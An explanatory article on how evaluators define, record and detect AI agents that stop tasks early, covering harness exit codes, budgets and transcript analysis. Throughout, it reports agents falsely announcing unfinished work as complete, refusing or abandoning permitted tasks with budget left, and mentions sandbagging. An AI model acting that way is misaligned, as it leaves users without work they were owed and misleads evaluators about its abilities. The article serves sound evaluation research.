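# Measuring and Classifying Premature Termination in AI Agent Evaluations

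## What it means for an agent to stop too early

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Premature termination, or an early stop, occurs when an agent stops working on a task before finishing it, although it still has the means to continue. Evaluators see early stops when they test agents on long tasks, and they then have to decide what to conclude about the model from a failed attempt.

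In an invented example, an evaluator gives an agent a folder of 40 supplier invoices and asks for a spreadsheet with the total of each. The agent may read and write up to 1 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). It reads six invoices, enters their totals correctly, and calls a tool named "submit" with the message "The spreadsheet is complete." It has used 70,000 tokens. The test software compares the spreadsheet with the correct one, finds 34 rows missing, and stores a score of 0, for "fail".

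A run is the whole attempt, from the first instruction to the recorded end, and the 1 million tokens are its token budget. The scaffold is the program that gives the model its tools and keeps it working. It sends the model the instructions, and the model answers with some text and, usually, a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This is the agent loop, and its most common form is ReAct, from "reasoning and acting". Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. In the version of ReAct that Inspect's *ReAct Agent* documentation describes, the loop runs until the model calls the submit tool. Models sometimes reply without calling any tool, often by oversight, and Inspect then sends a message that tells the model to proceed or to submit. *Async-RBench*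 (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several jobs at once, instead labels such a reply an incomplete stop.

The harness is the test software that starts runs, enforces limits, records how runs end and scores them. It also keeps the transcript, which is the full log of instructions, messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, where available, the model's reasoning. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists. In the invoice run, the transcript ends with the agent claiming it has finished, but the outcome is six rows out of 40.

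### Four conditions

A run is an early stop if four things are true of it:

1. The agent chose to end the run or to stop working.
2. The task was unfinished at that point.
3. Usable budget remained.
4. The task was feasible.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a paper on the automatic analysis of agent failures, uses a looser definition of premature termination: stopping before the required end conditions hold. Its formal test, ¬goalMet(last output, end requirements), checks only whether the goal was unmet. Read literally, it also counts runs that the harness cut off at their limit and runs on tasks that nobody could have finished. Those failures have different causes and remedies, so the definition should also require that the agent chose to stop, had budget left, and was working on a feasible task.

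An agent "chose" to stop if the model produced the output that ended the work and no outside rule forced the end; the word doesn't imply intention. An evaluator can usually tell from the log, which contains either a call to the submit tool or a notice that a limit was reached. But an agent can stop working long before its run ends. In a study of 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, the UK AI Security Institute let a run end only when the agent found the right answer, filled its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". An evaluator who looked only at how these runs ended would have seen exhausted limits, so the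 relevant budget is the amount left when the agent stopped working.

It is easy to establish whether a task was unfinished when the harness can count its parts, as with invoice rows, but harder for an essay or a research report. The agent's own announcement that it has finished is poor evidence. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built 288 snapshots of tasks in which the correct decision was to continue, and a rule based on the completion signal classified 252 of them as complete. Liu planted the faults deliberately, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents err in ordinary use, but it does show that the signal guarantees little. Answers that are complete in form but wrong also require judgement. Such a run is an ordinary failure if the agent did the work carefully, but it can fairly be called unfinished if the agent skipped a check that the task plainly needed and that it had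 the budget to make.

The harness logs how much budget is left, but the evaluator has to work out how much of it is usable. Inspect can limit time, messages, tokens, model calls and cost in the same run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* page, and an agent with most of its tokens but only two minutes left can do very little. An agent can meet the condition without knowing its budget. The agents in *Compiled Agency* (2026), which wrote programs to play games, received no budget or deadline, and how long each worked depended mostly on its model and hardly on the game.

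Feasibility is the condition that can least often be determined from logs. A task is feasible if it can be solved with the available tools and within the limits, whether or not this particular agent would have solved it. The best proof is a reference solution, meaning a known solution that passes every check. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) obtained this proof for every task in their benchmark of simulated business workflows. Before any model attempted a task, a rule-based program had to complete it with the same public tools. They then set the limit on tool calls to the number the program had used, plus a margin.

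One of their runs meets all four conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had to complete 81 pages of documentation and was allowed 1,715 tool attempts. After 172 attempts it had completed 11 pages and submitted a final answer. The harness sent a neutral request for confirmation, and the model submitted again without using any tools. At its earlier pace, the other 70 pages would have taken about 1,100 more attempts, and it had 1,543 left.

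### Three kinds of early stop

In an early submission, the agent hands in unfinished or unchecked work as final, such as a spreadsheet with six of 40 rows filled in and a note that it is complete. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Agent in a Bottle*. They gave agents millions of product listings to label and a budget of 5 million tokens, weighted so that cheaper kinds of token counted for less. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that displayed the first 49 lines and a warning that the output was capped. The model concluded that the file held 49 items, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. It seems to have simply misjudged the size of the job, but the run is still an early submission because the category describes what the agent did, whatever the cause.

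Giving up is an early stop in which the agent says it cannot finish or just stops trying. For example, after six invoices the agent writes "I am unable to extract the remaining totals" and ends the run, though the other files open normally. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, listed a similar behavior in its guidelines for evaluators, in which the agent decides to attempt only an easier version of the task with plenty of tokens left. This counts as giving up if the agent admits the substitution, and as an early submission if it presents the easier version as the finished job.

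In a refusal to continue, the agent declines to do the work. In a hard refusal it declines outright, such as by saying "I can't help with financial documents." In a soft refusal it makes some attempts and then stops engaging, for example by explaining to the user how to type in the other 34 totals by hand and calling no more tools. METR called this "laziness" in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's category of "eventual soft refusals" is wider, since it includes claims that the task is impossible, which count here as giving up. The institute tested models released between February 2024 and May 2025, so its rates are largely out of date. Even among those models, the newest from each of the two developers showed almost no soft refusals on the ten unsolved tasks that the institute scanned.

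### Four endings that look alike

A limit can cut the run off. The harness still scores whatever exists at that moment, and in Inspect the verdict is nearly always "incorrect". The Inspect documentation describes the agent as "forced to give up", but this differs from giving up in the sense above because the agent didn't choose to stop. Cut-offs are common. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the token limit ended 21 of the 60 main runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered its answer file. Cut-offs can also hide ability. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21 runs without enforcing the limit, Claude Opus 5's average score at recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The remedy for a cut-off is a higher limit or an agent that uses tokens more carefully, neither of which would have helped the agent that stopped at 49 answers.

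A second source of confusion is software failure, such as a container crashing, the connection to the model dropping, or a bug in the scoring code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions that its evaluations, of around 1,000 runs per model, often need restarts because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. A failure is easy to recognise when it leaves an error in the log. It is harder to recognise when a tool returns nothing and the agent then reports that it cannot continue, because the last log entry is the agent's own even though the test broke before the agent stopped.

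Sometimes the task was impossible, and stopping was correct. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. In its example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. Evaluators have to check the environment to know whether a task is impossible, because the agent's own statement isn't enough. One model in the UK study wrote a long farewell to the user that blamed its failure on "our lack of access to the critical program files". The model was right to stop if the files really were missing, but otherwise it gave up. *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge their own budget needs, lets a model answer "impossible" instead of giving an estimate, and measures this kind of error by reporting the rate of false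 aborts alongside the tokens saved.

An agent may also be right to ask for help. Suppose two of the invoices are illegible and only the evaluator has the originals. An agent that asks for them does what a competent bookkeeper would do, provided that someone can answer. Some scaffolds allow this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Intervention* page, for example, shows how to give an agent a tool for asking a user questions. If no human is present and the instructions make that clear, asking the same question amounts to stopping work. METR listed waiting for confirmation or approval among the failures that an evaluator should fix and not count against the model.

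### What a failed run is taken to show

A pass/fail score merges nearly all of these endings. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* page, Inspect by default excludes crashes during scoring from the average but counts a refusal or an empty reply as zero, like a wrong answer. Readers then tend to conclude that the agent could not do the task, when the run may show only that it did not. In 2024, METR made this distinction by separating "spurious" failures, which a small change to training, scaffold or software would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. It listed submitting an unchecked answer with budget left as a spurious failure. At the time, METR described the scheme as untested, informed guesswork.

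Recent models still stop early. Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on tasks of increasing length. On the shortest tasks, 2.4% of failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their tool allowance. On the longest tasks, 54.0% did. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two models on a set of difficult security tasks. The models ended more than nine in ten runs themselves with budget left, and they made further verified progress when told to continue.

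An agent that stopped early might not have succeeded by continuing. It may have stopped because it had run out of ideas, in which case a larger budget would help little. But the setup can greatly affect the success rate. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 18% of runs under the main SkillHorizon scaffold and in 84% under OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, while its failed final answers fell from 38 to eight. The scaffolds also differed in their tools, provider connection and handling of long conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from stopping later. Still, 18% was clearly a poor estimate of what the model could do on those tasks.

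Misclassifying early stops can distort conclusions about both capability and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of what a model can do. An evaluator who counts early stops as inability may report that a model is weaker, and perhaps safer, than it is. The UK AI Security Institute decided that it could not comment on whether B4, the model that refused in at least 30% of its attempts, was able to solve the tasks it had not attempted. A sandbagging model could submit early, but so could one that had misread the length of a file. The transcript of the 49-answer run suggests that the model misread a tool output, but the low score alone would have been consistent with either explanation.

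## What the test software records when a run ends

An evaluator looking for early stops usually begins with the exit status, the code a harness stores to record how a run ended. This code can show that a limit or an error ended the run, but not why an agent ended its own run. Some harnesses also use the same code for work the agent submitted and work the software collected after cutting the agent off.

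### Submission in SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent

SWE-agent is a scaffold for programming tasks. Evaluators often use it with SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports, in which the agent must change an existing project's code so that a set of tests passes. A run produces a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. The agent runs a submit command to mark its work as finished, and SWE-agent stores the status "submitted".

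When a run hits its cost limit, the SWE-agent software submits whatever changes the model has made so far. It has done this since its first version in 2024. In runs from that year with Claude 3 Opus, the software submitted 1,048 patches at the cost limit, while the model submitted 882 itself. In more recent logs, such a run has the status "submitted" with the limit or error in brackets, as in "submitted (exit_cost)". If the model has changed nothing, the status is just "exit_cost".

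This is a reasonable way to score runs, because an unfinished patch sometimes works (35 of those 1,048 automatic submissions passed the tests). But it means that "submitted" no longer implies that the agent thought it had finished, or even that it ran the submit command. An evaluator who treats every status beginning with "submitted" as the agent's decision will count some cut-off runs as early submissions.

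A much shorter version of the scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, ends runs differently. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a developer's walkthrough of the code, lists "Submitted" and "LimitsExceeded" as the two events that end a run, the second applying to the cost or step limit. If a reply is malformed or a command takes too long, the program adds an error message to the conversation and continues. The walkthrough describes "Submitted" as "Task completed successfully", but the program only checks that a command's output starts with a fixed completion phrase. An agent that prints the phrase after changing one line of a ten-line fix gets the same status as one that has solved the task.

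EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit whose loop is modelled on mini-SWE-agent, requires the model to print the completion phrase followed by the patch. In this design, a run that hits a limit produces no patch, however much code the agent has changed. The same cut-off run could therefore produce a patch and the status "submitted (exit_cost)" in SWE-agent, but no patch and the status "LimitsExceeded" in mini-SWE-agent.

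The SWE-bench scorer, a separate program that applies each patch and runs the tests, has its own categories. It reports how many patches resolved the problem, failed to resolve it, were empty or led to an error. An error means that the scorer got no test results, for example because it could not apply the patch or the tests took too long. An empty patch could come from an agent that gave up without editing anything or from one that hit a limit before it could print its changes. The scorer's count of "submitted" tasks covers every entry in the file it receives, including empty patches.

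### Limits in Inspect and stop reasons from model APIs

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a run in Inspect that reaches a limit ends early without an error, so it doesn't appear among the crashes. The log stores the number of model calls. If the evaluator set a token limit, the log also stores that limit and the number of tokens used.

How Inspect measures a budget affects how much of it appears to be left. A token limit can count all tokens, only those the model writes, or a weighted mix. The ordinary time limit counts all elapsed time, while the working limit excludes time spent waiting, such as when the model provider temporarily refuses requests because of heavy traffic. A run that reaches the ordinary time limit may therefore have spent much of its time waiting.

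Some limits end part of the work without ending the run. An evaluator can let the main agent call a second agent as a tool and give the second agent its own limit. When the second agent reaches that limit, Inspect returns a message to the main agent, and the run continues. The main agent may then submit whatever it has. The final status would correctly show that the main agent submitted, but the evaluator would have to look further back in the log to find that a limit had stopped the second agent.

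Model APIs, the services through which a scaffold calls a model, return a stop reason with each reply, indicating why the model stopped writing that one message. Anthropic's API, for instance, returns "end_turn" when the model finished its reply naturally, "tool_use" when it asked to use a tool, "max_tokens" when the reply reached its length limit, and "refusal" when the provider's safety filters intervened. OpenAI's API for chat models makes similar distinctions under other names.

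None of these values describes the run as a whole. An agent that writes "All 40 totals are in the spreadsheet" and one that writes "I am unable to extract the remaining totals" can both return "end_turn". A refusal in the model's own words, like those of the model B4 in the UK study, can also have the same value as a normal reply. If the length limit on a single reply cuts it off before the model has asked for a tool, the scaffold receives a message without a tool call, as it would from an agent that had stopped working. This limit is separate from the run's token budget, so a reply can be cut off with nearly all of the budget left.

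Stop reasons are still worth keeping, because they can rule out a mechanical explanation for a strange final message. The evaluator should also store the name of the model that wrote each reply. Inspect's cost accounting provides for "refusal fallback", in which a provider passes a refused request to another model. Without that name, the evaluator could attribute the second model's behavior to the model under test.

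### Exit statuses in 730 runs per model

The software company nilenso has published exit statuses for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same type. Each model attempted the same 730 tasks in SWE-agent. Both models date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest available, but the problem with the codes doesn't depend on the model. The counts below come from nilenso's *Reference Tables*, with each limit or error split by whether the harness ended up with a patch.

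| How the run ended | Sonnet 4.5, patch | Sonnet 4.5, no patch | GPT-5, patch | GPT-5, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean submission | 643 | – | 438 | – |
| Command timeout | 17 | 1 | 78 | 24 |
| Context window full | 2 | 0 | 63 | 9 |
| Unspecified error | 37 | 9 | 20 | 53 |
| Total time limit | 3 | 1 | 18 | 13 |
| Cost limit | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malformed replies | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Blank status | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
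| **Total** | **718** | **12** | **623** | **107** |

Sonnet 4.5 had 643 clean submissions, 75 submissions with an error condition and 12 runs without a submission. The figures for GPT-5 were 438, 185 and 107. For the submissions with an error condition, nilenso says the agent produced a submission and the harness also recorded an error. But a separate count of the agents' commands shows that the harness must have made many of these submissions itself.

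GPT-5 ran the submit command 537 times. If each of its 438 clean submissions used at least one of those commands, at most 99 were left for the 185 submissions with an error, so the agent never ran the command in at least 86 of the 185. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5, which ran the command 656 times, gives at least 62 of 75. The true numbers may be higher, because an agent can run the command more than once in the same run. Both figures assume that nilenso's classifier, which looks for the word "submit" at the start of a command, detected the command in every clean run.

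So many of GPT-5's runs may have ended in an error partly because the model was a poor match for the SWE-agent scaffold. nilenso flagged 19.9% of GPT-5's steps as failures, against 4.8% of Sonnet 4.5's, and 91.8% of the GPT-5 failures came from difficulties with the tools. For example, GPT-5 called a patching command that did not exist in the environment 968 times, and it often left a stray bracket at the end of a command. However, the tables do not link these faults to particular exit statuses.

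Overall, Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 36.3%, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Among runs that produced a patch, the rates were 44.4% and 42.5%, a gap of less than two points. The second comparison may not be fairer, since the runs without a patch may have been on harder tasks. But the overall rates alone don't show that much of the difference coincided with runs in which GPT-5 produced no patch to score.

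No status in the table means "gave up". The closest is "exit_command", which nilenso lists for a single run by the model GLM 4.5 in a version of the tables that covers four models. This status probably means that the agent typed "exit", since *SWE-agent* (2026), a technical study of the program, describes that action as a way to end a run. Even if so, the status wouldn't show why the agent typed it, and an agent could exit because it believed it had finished.

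Agents that stop early in SWE-agent will therefore mostly be recorded as clean submissions, along with successful runs and careful but wrong ones. Even if all 319 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 solved were clean submissions, another 324 clean submissions failed. GPT-5 solved 265 tasks, and at least 173 of its clean submissions failed. Some of these agents probably worked thoroughly and still got the answer wrong, and others may have submitted a patch without running a single test, but the exit status is the same for both.

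Which runs count as submitted also affects comparisons unrelated to early stops. nilenso's *Checking my model vibes against SWE-Bench Pro* (2026) compares the two models' cost, tokens and time only on tasks where both submitted. This is sensible, because a run that crashed after five minutes would otherwise look cheap. But as few as 351 tasks could qualify if only clean submissions count, while at least 611 qualify if any patch counts. The broader definition would also include runs whose length reflects a timeout rather than the agent's decision to finish.

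### A cost limit described as giving up

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for an ending that the harness imposed. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Their introductory figure shows two SWE-agent runs on the same task, a one-line fix in the web framework Django. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and submitted a correct patch. GPT-4, a much older model, found the correct file but then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors in 36 actions.

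The figure appears to show the GPT-4 run ending with the caption "Gives up" and the status "exit_cost", which means that the run reached its cost limit. GPT-4 had wasted most of its budget on edits that didn't work, but it was still trying, so the run was a cut-off under the definitions used here. Telling the agent to keep going would therefore have achieved nothing without a larger budget, and even then it might only have made more syntax errors. A better editing tool would have been a more promising remedy.

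The caption doesn't affect the study's statistical results, which are based on the sequence of actions in each run. But the method gives little information about how runs end. Mehtiyev and Assunção translate every action into one of 13 symbols, and they give the submit command the same symbol as minor commands such as changing directory. Their dataset should contain 9,500 runs (19 agents on 500 tasks), but 126 are missing, which they attribute to timeouts or infrastructure failures. The remaining runs don't show how those attempts would have ended.

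### Runs that the evaluator ends to save money

Some evaluators now stop runs deliberately because testing agents has become expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935 for three recent models. Developers may repeat the test dozens of times while they adjust an agent. *EarlyEval* reduces the cost by predicting a run's result before it finishes.

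The method uses two classifiers, small statistical models trained on past runs with known results. After each step, one estimates the probability that the agent will succeed and the other estimates the probability that it will fail. Both use the agent's actions so far, the text of the task, the tool outputs and, where available, a known solution. If either probability reaches a threshold the evaluator set in advance, the software halts the agent and records the predicted result as its score.

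Shi and colleagues tested this on 7,805 SWE-bench Verified runs by 16 models, judging each model with classifiers trained without that model's runs. With a threshold of 0.95, the method halted about 35% of runs and predicted 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of the steps and changed the models' success rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points. This trade-off seems worthwhile for someone who only wants to rank models.

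Halting runs with a failure classifier is less suitable for studying early stops. A halted run can look exactly like an agent stopping early, with a feasible task unfinished and plenty of budget left. But the evaluator ended the run, so the ending must not count against the agent. The classifier also halts some runs that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, it halted 14.4% of runs and was right about 96.7% of them, so roughly 37 of some 1,120 halts were wrong. On Terminal-Bench, with a threshold of 0.90 and no runs by the same model in the training data, about one in ten halts was wrong. One agent there, OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5, received a success rate 4.6 points below its true one.

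Halting a run also removes evidence of whether the agent would have quit. The classifiers' inputs include signs of a stall, such as repeated actions and long stretches without an edit. Agents that are about to give up probably often show the same signs, so the software may halt them just before they quit. If the agents in the training data usually failed after a certain kind of stall, the classifier may also halt a newer, more persistent agent that would have recovered. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents stop early should let the runs finish, or at least leave halted runs out of the calculation and report how many there were.

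Similar methods exist for ordinary use. *EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks to stop a coding agent when continuing seems unlikely to help. It stopped early on 11% of issues and reduced costs by 32% on average. If an agent has such a system built in, its logs need a separate code for these stops, because the agent's software makes the decision rather than its model.

### A minimal record for every run

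Recording six pieces of information would prevent most of these confusions. The table below shows them for the invoice run from the first section and for an invented coding run that SWE-agent stopped at its cost limit.

| Field | Invoice run | Coding run |
|---|---|---|
| Who ended the run | Agent | Harness, at the cost limit |
| Budget used and left | 70,000 tokens used, 930,000 left | $2.00 used, nothing left |
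| Last action | Call to the submit tool | Edit to a source file |
| Last test result | No test | Two tests failing, before the last edit |
| Final message | "The spreadsheet is complete." | None |
| Automatic submission | No | Yes |

The first field needs at least four values: agent, limit, error and evaluator. The harness should also store its original stop code, since "limit" alone doesn't distinguish a full context window from an exhausted cost budget. It should also store any message that encouraged the agent to finish. For example, METR reminds agents to submit when they are near the token limit, and an agent that does so has ended its own run in response to the scaffold's reminder.

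Budget figures should show how much of every limit in force had been used when the agent stopped working. The amount used can exceed the limit. Bernstein, a program that assigns tickets to coding agents, refuses further tool calls once a ticket has exceeded its cost cap, and an example in its documentation shows $1.23 spent against a cap of $1.00. In Inspect, the reported cost can exceed the limit because the total includes calls by a monitor (a second model that watches the agent), which do not count towards the limit.

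The number of steps or tokens used is hard to interpret without other runs on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each of their 19 agents took longer on average when it failed than when it succeeded. Agents tend to work longer on difficult tasks, which they are also more likely to fail. But when they compared agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. A short run is therefore more suspicious if other agents needed much longer to solve that task.

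The last test result is useful only if the record shows which tests the agent ran and whether it changed the code afterwards. nilenso points out that most of the existing tests in SWE-bench Pro pass before the agent has done anything. An agent could run those tests, see no failures, then make a faulty edit and submit it. Its log would show a passing result that provides no evidence about the patch.

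The harness should record the agent's final message verbatim, along with the stop reason from the API and the name of the model that replied. It should also have a separate yes-or-no field for whether the submission was automatic. Without that field for each of the SWE-bench Pro runs, only a minimum number of automatic submissions could be calculated from the published totals.

When Bernstein halts an agent for cost, it already saves part of this record: the amount spent, the cap, the reason, the last tool call and the unfinished work. This lets a person decide whether the ticket deserves a larger budget. A harness could store the same details for runs that end with a normal submission. Ideally, it should do this before deleting the agent's environment, because afterwards nobody can rerun the tests on the files as the agent left them.

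## Searching transcripts for runs that stopped early

Exit statuses cannot separate an early submission from a careful attempt, so evaluators have to look for early stops in the transcripts. A large test produces thousands of these, many of them too long to read in full. A practical search uses cheap checks to pick out candidates, which a person or a language model then reads closely:

1. Read a sample of failed runs.
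2. Plot the lengths of all runs, separately for each model.
3. Calculate how much of each budget remained when the agent stopped working.
4. Look for long stretches in which the agent called no useful tools.
5. Search for phrases that agents use when they refuse, give up or claim to have finished.
6. Look for work that agents submitted without testing it.
7. Read a random sample of the runs that no check flagged, to estimate how many early stops the search missed.

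None of these checks can prove that a run stopped early. The evaluator still has to confirm that the task was unfinished and feasible.

### The UK AI Security Institute's transcript study

The UK AI Security Institute used several of these checks in its 2025 study, the source of the B4 example in the first section. It tested nine models, A1 to A4 from one developer and B1 to B5 from another, with higher numbers for newer models. Each model attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, which produced the 6,390 transcripts. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, for example by breaking into a server or taking apart a program. The figures are out of date, but the methods still apply.

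The agent could run Python, use a command line, and use two other tools to analyse compiled programs. It could submit any number of flags, and a wrong one did not end the run. It was instructed to work without user input and to be tenacious. Whenever it replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent an automatic "continue" message.

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The institute found the refusals and resignations only when it examined the transcripts behind these success rates.

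### Reading a sample of failures

The institute's researchers began by reading failed runs from ten tasks. They found that B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright, while A1, B2 and B3 made an attempt and then stopped engaging. B4 typed refusals such as "I'm sorry" into the submit tool, which is meant for flags. Few evaluators would have thought to search for that in advance. Reading first is worthwhile mainly because it reveals unexpected behaviors like this, which evaluators can then write searches for.

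A small sample can easily miss rare behavior. If 5% of failed runs are early stops, a random sample of 20 failed runs will contain none 36% of the time, and a sample of 50 will contain none 8% of the time. Reading transcripts also gives poor estimates of how common a behavior is unless readers follow a fixed protocol. The institute acknowledged that its own review needed a tighter one.

Evaluators can improve the sample by choosing some runs deliberately. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends including transcripts of different lengths, tasks the model should have solved, and tasks on which repeated attempts gave mixed results. Mixed results are especially useful because a single genuine success proves that the task was feasible. The paper also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts to cover more of them.

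Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from the database before their analysis. An agent that quits immediately may leave an almost empty transcript, so an evaluator searching for early stops should find out why such runs are empty before deleting them.

### Run length

Looking for early stops among the shortest runs would have failed in the institute's data. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. B4's refused runs were among the longest, at about 800 messages each.

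The runs in which B4 refused were long because of the scaffold's rules. B4 submitted its refusal through the submit tool, the tool rejected it as an incorrect flag, and B4 refused again. It called the tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of about 85 per attempt. If the first submission had ended the run, as it does in many harnesses, the same behavior would have produced some of the shortest runs in the study. Evaluators should therefore look for unusual clusters of runs at any length. The institute discovered the extent of B4's refusals by investigating why so many of its runs were about equally long.

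Short failed runs are still worth reading. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project but stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction". This run would stand out in a plot of run lengths.

The main source of false alarms is short tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, warns that a short run may be an early failure or a quick, successful lookup. Removing successful runs from the plot helps, although an agent can also fail quickly because it made a mistake, not because it stopped early.

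Averages can hide the pattern, so the evaluator has to plot failed runs separately to see it. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents answered 200 questions using a chemistry simulator, with up to 24 steps per question. The median run was seven or eight steps across the five agents that completed the benchmark. But more than 60% of the failures by Claude Opus and Sonnet ran to the 24-step limit, compared with under 10% of those by the GPT agents. When the GPT agents failed, they had mostly committed to an answer too soon.

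### Unused budget

The share of a limit left is 1 minus the fraction used. In the invoice run from the first section, the share left is 1 − 70,000/1,000,000, or 93%. When a run has several limits, the smallest share matters most, because the run ends when it reaches any one of them. As B4's refused runs show, the calculation should count only what the agent had used when it last did useful work.

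Unlike a phrase search, this check doesn't depend on the agent's wording. However, it misses agents that quit shortly before a limit, and it also flags agents that worked carefully but submitted a wrong answer and had a generous budget.

The number of candidates depends heavily on the benchmark. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent arranges a patient's care with insurers, clinics and suppliers. *DevicesWorld* (2026) covers tasks that span several devices, *Reveree* (2026) covers reverse engineering programs, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) covers long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit.

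| Benchmark | Failed runs that the agent ended | Failed runs that a limit ended |
|---|---|---|
| BABA-Bench | 71% | at most 29% |
| DevicesWorld | 58% | 42% |
| Reveree | 25% | at least 69% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | at most 19% | 79% |

The 71% in BABA-Bench is 744 of the 1,053 runs that did not reach every required outcome. In those 744 runs, the agent called a "finish" tool with work still open, even though the benchmark's software had verified that each case was solvable. Only 3% of the 744 contained no action that could change the case, so a search for runs without such actions would have missed nearly all of them. An agent that has used all 150 of its actions may still call "finish" once, so the evaluator should check the action count before treating the call as an early stop.

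The low figure for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench may partly reflect its time limit, since an agent that runs out of time is cut off before it can quit. Rates also differ greatly between models on the same benchmark, so a single rate for all models can be misleading. In *Reveree*, giving up accounted for 98% of the Codex agent's failures but only 24% of GPT-5.4's, most of which came from exhausting its budget.

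Evaluators also have to decide how much unused budget is enough to flag a run. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks with a limit of 50 steps, treats every failed run that ended before the limit as stopping too soon. This rule flags a run in which GPT-5.4 found the right taxi fare but stopped after eight steps without pressing the final "Request" button. It also flags one in which Claude Opus stopped after 44 steps, with only six left. Flagging only runs that left at least half the budget unused would produce fewer doubtful candidates, but it would miss agents that work for a long time and then quit.

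Research projects show why each budget needs its own calculation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations", in which an agent was given the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's original authors graded its attempt. In each of the two main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers, and both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent.

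Unspent model credit is weaker evidence of stopping early when the agent is also nearly out of time. One agent submitted its final draft with 59% of its model credit left but only two of its 144 hours remaining. It had used its credit poorly, perhaps by running too little work in parallel, but it had almost no time to continue. There is stronger evidence in the case of an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

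Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. An evaluator who checked only for unused time would have flagged this run as an early stop, even though the agent had no money left to continue. Checking only for unused money would have flagged the first agent's run but not this one.

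### Stretches without useful tool calls

An agent that has stopped working usually stops using its tools, even if its run continues. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, the automatic "continue" messages made this easy to count. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute's shorter summary of the study, reports two agents below 50%.

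The institute also plotted message length and tool use during ten tasks that no model had solved. A1, B2 and B3 wrote more long messages as the runs went on, and they made few calls to Python or the command line where their messages were long. The median message from these three models was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. In some of the long messages, the model gave up. In one, B2 said that it had explored every feasible step, then thanked the user and said goodbye.

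The institute showed this relationship in plots but did not test it statistically. Long messages can also contain useful planning, so they are a weaker sign than missing tool calls. The two together are more convincing, especially near the end of a failed run.

A count of all tool calls would have missed B4. Its tool-call rate was close to 100%, because each refusal it typed into the submit tool counted as a call. Counting only Python and command-line calls solves this problem, because B4 hardly used either tool on seven of the ten unsolved tasks. The same adjustment matters for B1, since 80% of its tool calls were submissions.

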